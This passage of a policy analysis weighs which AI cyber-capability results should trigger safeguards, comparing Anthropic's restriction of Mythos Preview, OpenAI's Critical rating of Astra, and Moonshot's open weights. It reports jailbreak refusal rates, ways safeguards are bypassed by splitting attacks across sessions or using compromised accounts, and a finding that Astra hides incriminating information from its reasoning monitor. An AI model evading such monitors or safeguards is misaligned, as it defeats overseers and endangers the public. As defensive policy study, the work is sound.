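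The Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development at Critical, but the legal document has no such rule for Tier 3. In the legal document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at any tier if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI applies this document to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

### Reliability, stealth and campaigns

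The table compares the four definitions that have published wording:

| Threshold | Discovery and exploit development | Reliability and stealth | Whole attacks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Together, in one example | No mention | Yes, in the other example | What the model automates |
| OpenAI, Critical | Together, in the zero-day condition | No mention | Yes, in the novel-attack condition | The model working alone with tools |
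| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Together | Both, but only in the examples | Yes | Help to small organisations |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | No mention | No mention | Only as "high impact cyber attacks" | Added harm from helping attackers |

Tier 2 shares most of its wording with High but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A model that needed millions of dollars of computing to run whole attacks might therefore count as High, because it removes the need for skilled people, but not reach Tier 2, because it would be little use to a small organisation.

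The High and Critical definitions do not require any particular success rate. The zero-day condition requires "functional" exploits, a term that, as ordinarily understood, includes an exploit that works one time in five. Such an exploit would count towards Critical even if the danger were an attack on a single well-guarded target.

Tier 2 is the only one of the four that covers stealth. Its examples describe a model capable of "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns, and of operating consistently enough to do more damage or avoid discovery, so a fast, noisy attack can also qualify. The examples for Tier 3 include sustained operations and adapting to strong defences but do not mention stealth. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's highest tier, or its Critical level, without anyone measuring whether it can avoid detection.

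## Which results should trigger safeguards

In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public although its safety policy did not require this, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers after placing the model in the company's highest risk category. Neither company based its decision on a single score, which was probably right because no single result is a good trigger for every safeguard. The evidence favours limiting public access once a model can reliably write exploits, and testing whether it can carry out whole attacks before anyone publishes its weights. A model's lead over freely available models is more useful for judging how long a restriction will help.

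### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) gives the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason for not releasing it generally. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when users asked it to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning. In a test with about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, the model took full control of the program's flow on ten fully patched targets. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each got past the second of the test's five severity levels only once.

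Anthropic's Firefox result is the easiest to check against earlier results. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. If those came from the 250-attempt test described in the system card, the success rate was 72%. But almost every success used the same two flaws, and the model exploited only four different flaws. The 181 exploits are therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview could reliably pick out a promising flaw and exploit it, but poor evidence about how many flaws it could exploit. The test also left out the browser's sandbox.

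Outside testers also found limits. The model failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. Anthropic restricted the model before anyone had shown that it could take over a well-defended network.

Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the system card. The assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. General release would apparently have complied with the policy, which can fairly be read both as a failure of the policy and as a sign that Anthropic was willing to do more than it had promised. The voluntary decision protected the public this time, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the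 policy, and a company under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

Anthropic gave the model to the Project Glasswing partners and monitored three kinds of use:

- *Prohibited use*, such as writing computer worms, which almost never has a harmless purpose.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as exploit development, which has some legitimate purposes but could do serious harm.
- *Dual use*, such as vulnerability detection, which is often legitimate.

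Anthropic blocked none of these automatically for the partners, so that they could do defensive work. For future models on general release, it planned to block the first kind and most of the second. In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards that block high-risk cyber tasks, while Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. Access therefore depended on a model's safeguards as well as its ability.

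### OpenAI rates Astra Critical

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for a final rating, OpenAI moved risky work into isolated environments, restricted the model's network access and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and monitored every use in which the model acted as an agent, including training. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standards.

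On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating, citing Astra's benchmark results and its exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. It began the release two days later, 27 days after the August announcement, starting with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access "over the coming days". It says it delayed parts of the release but does not say for how long. OpenAI imposed the two-week pause in training in response to the Hugging Face attack, so the pause should not be counted as a result of the rating.

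#### What the safeguards can do

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI says its fixed set of prompts came from attacking models told to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise particular attacks.

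Even 91.5% is not enough by itself, because if ten jailbreak attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and its conversations, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. When OpenAI tested the whole system, previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer led to successful exploits on *ExploitBench*, but new searches found jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development. OpenAI says it has added mitigations for these jailbreaks and is still testing those mitigations.

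Another monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is doing something its user did not authorise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Safeguards that depend on this reasoning may therefore become less effective as models improve.

#### Who gets which abilities

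Astra will do far more for users in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. The model completed 92% of tasks that asked for an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, compared with 2.4% under ordinary access. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams run against their own organisations, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even so, Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of which OpenAI presumably considers outside the programme's purpose.

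OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities and planned to expand access later. In November it added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for finding and validating exploitable flaws, which it offers to defenders through the same Daybreak programme.

These figures show that a developer can make the same model far less useful to the general public than to approved defenders for exploit development. They also show that this protection depends heavily on the approval process, because a stolen or wrongly approved account restores most of the capability the safeguards remove. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the risks it plans for.

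### Trigger one: reliable exploits for known flaws

The argument for triggering safeguards at this point is that a model that writes reliable exploits within hours removes the patch gap, the time people have had to install updates, whatever its other abilities. Anthropic's plan for general release draws the line roughly here, since it treats exploit development as high-risk and vulnerability detection as ordinary dual use.

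A simple example shows who would lose most. Suppose an organisation installs patches at fixed intervals, and each patch comes out at a random point between two of these dates. The table gives the average number of days for which a working exploit exists and the organisation has not yet updated:

| Installs patches every | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 days | 14 days |
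| 90 days | 20 days | 44 days |
| 365 days | 154 days | 182 days |

Fast exploit development matters for careful organisations as well as for neglected equipment. An organisation that patches monthly goes from no exposure to two weeks of exposure after each patch is released. For an organisation that patches once a year, exposure rises by only 18%, because it was already exposed for months.

Many organisations are in the lower rows. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial systems in which only 15% applied patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared stopping their machinery.

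IAPS also cites data in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The last figure is almost certainly too low an estimate for this year's flaws, because a flaw disclosed in March cannot show a six-month delay by April, so the early data include only the fastest attacks. VulnCheck's median of 80 days for the first half of 2026 has the same bias but is about a hundred times as long, which suggests that the two datasets measure different things. Both indicate faster exploitation, but neither shows how much of the change is due to AI.

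The best evidence against this trigger is VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws. This suggests that a shortage of exploits may not be limiting attackers, perhaps because they already have enough ways to break in.

A constant 1% exploitation rate is less reassuring when the number of flaws is growing. At that rate, attackers would exploit 500 of 50,000 flaws, and 1,000 if the total doubled. The figure also comes from a period in which developers restricted their best exploit-writing models or put safeguards on them, so it cannot show what attackers would do with unrestricted access. It weakens predictions of immediate disaster more than the case for the safeguard trigger.

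### Trigger two: whole attacks on defended targets

People who prefer a later trigger can point out that skilled attackers have long been able to find flaws and write or buy exploits. On this view, a model that helps with one of these stages saves time for people who were already dangerous. The new danger comes when the model replaces the whole team, so that someone with no skill can attack a well-defended organisation. A later trigger would also leave defenders free to use the earlier abilities. OpenAI's novel-attack condition for a Critical rating is close to such a trigger.

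Skilled operators are a bottleneck. IAPS notes that people can spend days or weeks on a single campaign, much of that time looking for gaps and working out a route. A model that does this work could make it worthwhile to attack thousands of organisations that were previously too small.

That same point is also a reason not to wait for success on defended targets, since most of those thousands of organisations have poor defences. IAPS describes an attacker who reportedly used AI to automate parts of a campaign against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026. In under two months, the attacker compromised hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. At the time, no model had completed even the undefended version of UK AISI's company network.

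If "defended" means a network with people who respond to alerts, the late trigger would also have missed Mythos Preview, because nobody had tested the model against such a network. It would have missed Astra too, whose best range result, on Zero Energy, came from a network without such a team. When hardly anyone runs the test a trigger depends on, the trigger will not fire, whether or not the model is safe.

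A safeguard that triggers only on a complete attack is hard to enforce at the level of individual requests, because each request may contain only part of the attack. OpenAI says it assesses risk across whole operations because a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful attack. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used this approach, giving Claude small technical tasks.

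#### An exploit trigger is not enough either

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most useful case for comparing the first two triggers. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's unusually frank account of how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights, a safeguard aimed at the first trigger.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures than before, though neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Moonshot's attempt to limit the model's exploit writing may still have lowered its performance. But the result shows that, even after such an attempt, a model can be about as good at attacking simulated networks as the best widely tested closed models of June. A developer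 that tested only exploit development before publishing such a model would have missed this ability.

### Trigger three: more than attackers already have

The third approach compares the model with what is already available. Restricting a model mostly inconveniences honest users if criminals can download an equally capable one for free. But if nothing comparable exists, even a modestly better model may be worth holding back until defenders have used it. Google's framework uses a form of this approach.

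The main measurement comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The institute estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

The estimate that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months is based on GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and on cyber ranges it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, however, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier when it came out, so its lag on long attacks must have been more than seven months. The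 4 to 7 month range is therefore a reasonable figure for general cyber skills, but it should not be used to predict when anyone will be able to download a particular ability.

With that caveat, the estimate has held up well. In the spring, IAPS predicted that Chinese developers could match Mythos Preview by November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5, and UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Price matters too. At advertised prices, on tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker who accepts an older level of skill can afford about 45 times as many attempts for the same money.

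Seven months is useful but short, because an organisation that patches every quarter gets about two chances to update in that time, and the software's maker has to write the patch first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

The comparison is also unreliable for deciding whether a model is dangerous. If every developer measures its model against its rivals' latest ones, each release makes the next look like a small step, and none ever reaches the threshold for safeguards. Google's formal definition avoids this by always comparing with a world without generative AI, though Google's framework allows weaker safeguards once similar models are public. The lag is better suited to deciding how long a restriction is likely to be worthwhile and how quickly defenders need to act while it lasts.

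### Danger shown, or danger not ruled out?

A developer also has to choose how much proof it needs before it acts. It can wait until tests show that a model is dangerous, or act when tests fail to show that the model is safe. OpenAI did both with Astra. In August it tightened its internal controls because it could not rule out Critical ability, and in September it settled the rating.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to nearly every model, since failed attempts never prove that a model lacks an ability. The phrase is useful only if the developer also says how likely the danger has to be to trigger safeguards. OpenAI's August announcement refers to "strong enough performance" but gives no figure.

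A safeguard is worth having if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* is the harm the safeguard would prevent in that case, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the threshold for acting is a probability of 5%. The scenarios OpenAI plans for include a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions, so *H* could be far more than 20 times the cost of a few weeks' delay.

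Some safeguards are much more disruptive than others. Isolating a test environment mainly slows down the developer, who can undo it in a day. Refusing exploit requests from the public also hinders people with legitimate uses. For example, an open-source maintainer with ordinary access to Astra can rarely get it to write an exploit that would show whether a bug report is serious. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and to interrupt some work unrelated to security.

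Restricting the whole model to chosen partners hurts defenders the most, and it hurts some more than others. IAPS notes that Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large technology companies, and that the programme appeared to leave out major makers of industrial equipment such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Besides the usage credits for participants, Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. If the restriction was unnecessary, many of the people who most needed the model's help went without it for several months for no good reason.

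A developer that releases a hosted model too early can add safeguards later or withdraw it, though attackers will have had some use of it by then. UK AISI points out that a developer cannot recall open weights, and that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. It is therefore sensible to restrict the publication of weights and strengthen security inside the laboratory when tests have not ruled out a dangerous capability. It makes sense to require better evidence before limiting ordinary users of a hosted model, because those limits do more harm to defenders and are easier to correct.

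### Which safeguard for which result?

Developers and researchers have already linked particular results to particular responses:

| Result | Response | Who uses or proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can find flaws | Monitor, but mostly allow | Anthropic |
| The model can write exploits | Block most public requests, allow approved defenders | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Critical ability cannot be ruled out | Isolate the model, secure its weights, pause internal work that falls short | OpenAI |
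| Critical ability is confirmed | Strengthen refusals and monitoring before release, open advanced abilities in stages | OpenAI |
| A model with weights due for publication can write exploits | Reduce that ability first | Moonshot |
| Open models approach the frontier | Improve basic security and use AI in defence before they arrive | UK AISI, citing Britain's NCSC |
| Models find flaws faster than people can patch them | Fund patching, and start a version of Glasswing for industrial equipment | IAPS |

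The first two rows fit the evidence well. Defenders need to find flaws to repair them, but only some defenders need a working exploit, so an access programme can serve that smaller group. The two companies draw the boundary slightly differently. OpenAI also restricts large-scale automated searches for flaws by users outside its access programme, whereas Anthropic puts all vulnerability detection in its least restricted category. OpenAI's stricter rule is reasonable for someone scanning thousands of other people's programs, but it would be a poor rule for a maintainer scanning one of their own.

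Moonshot's response is the least proven. Most safeguards stop working once the weights are public, so reducing the ability itself is one of the few options left, and Moonshot deserves credit for trying it. But Maier points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out, when it was too late to change the decision. Moonshot could have let an outside institute test the final version first, on cyber ranges as well as exploit tasks. That would have shown how well the model could attack a network while there was still time to act.
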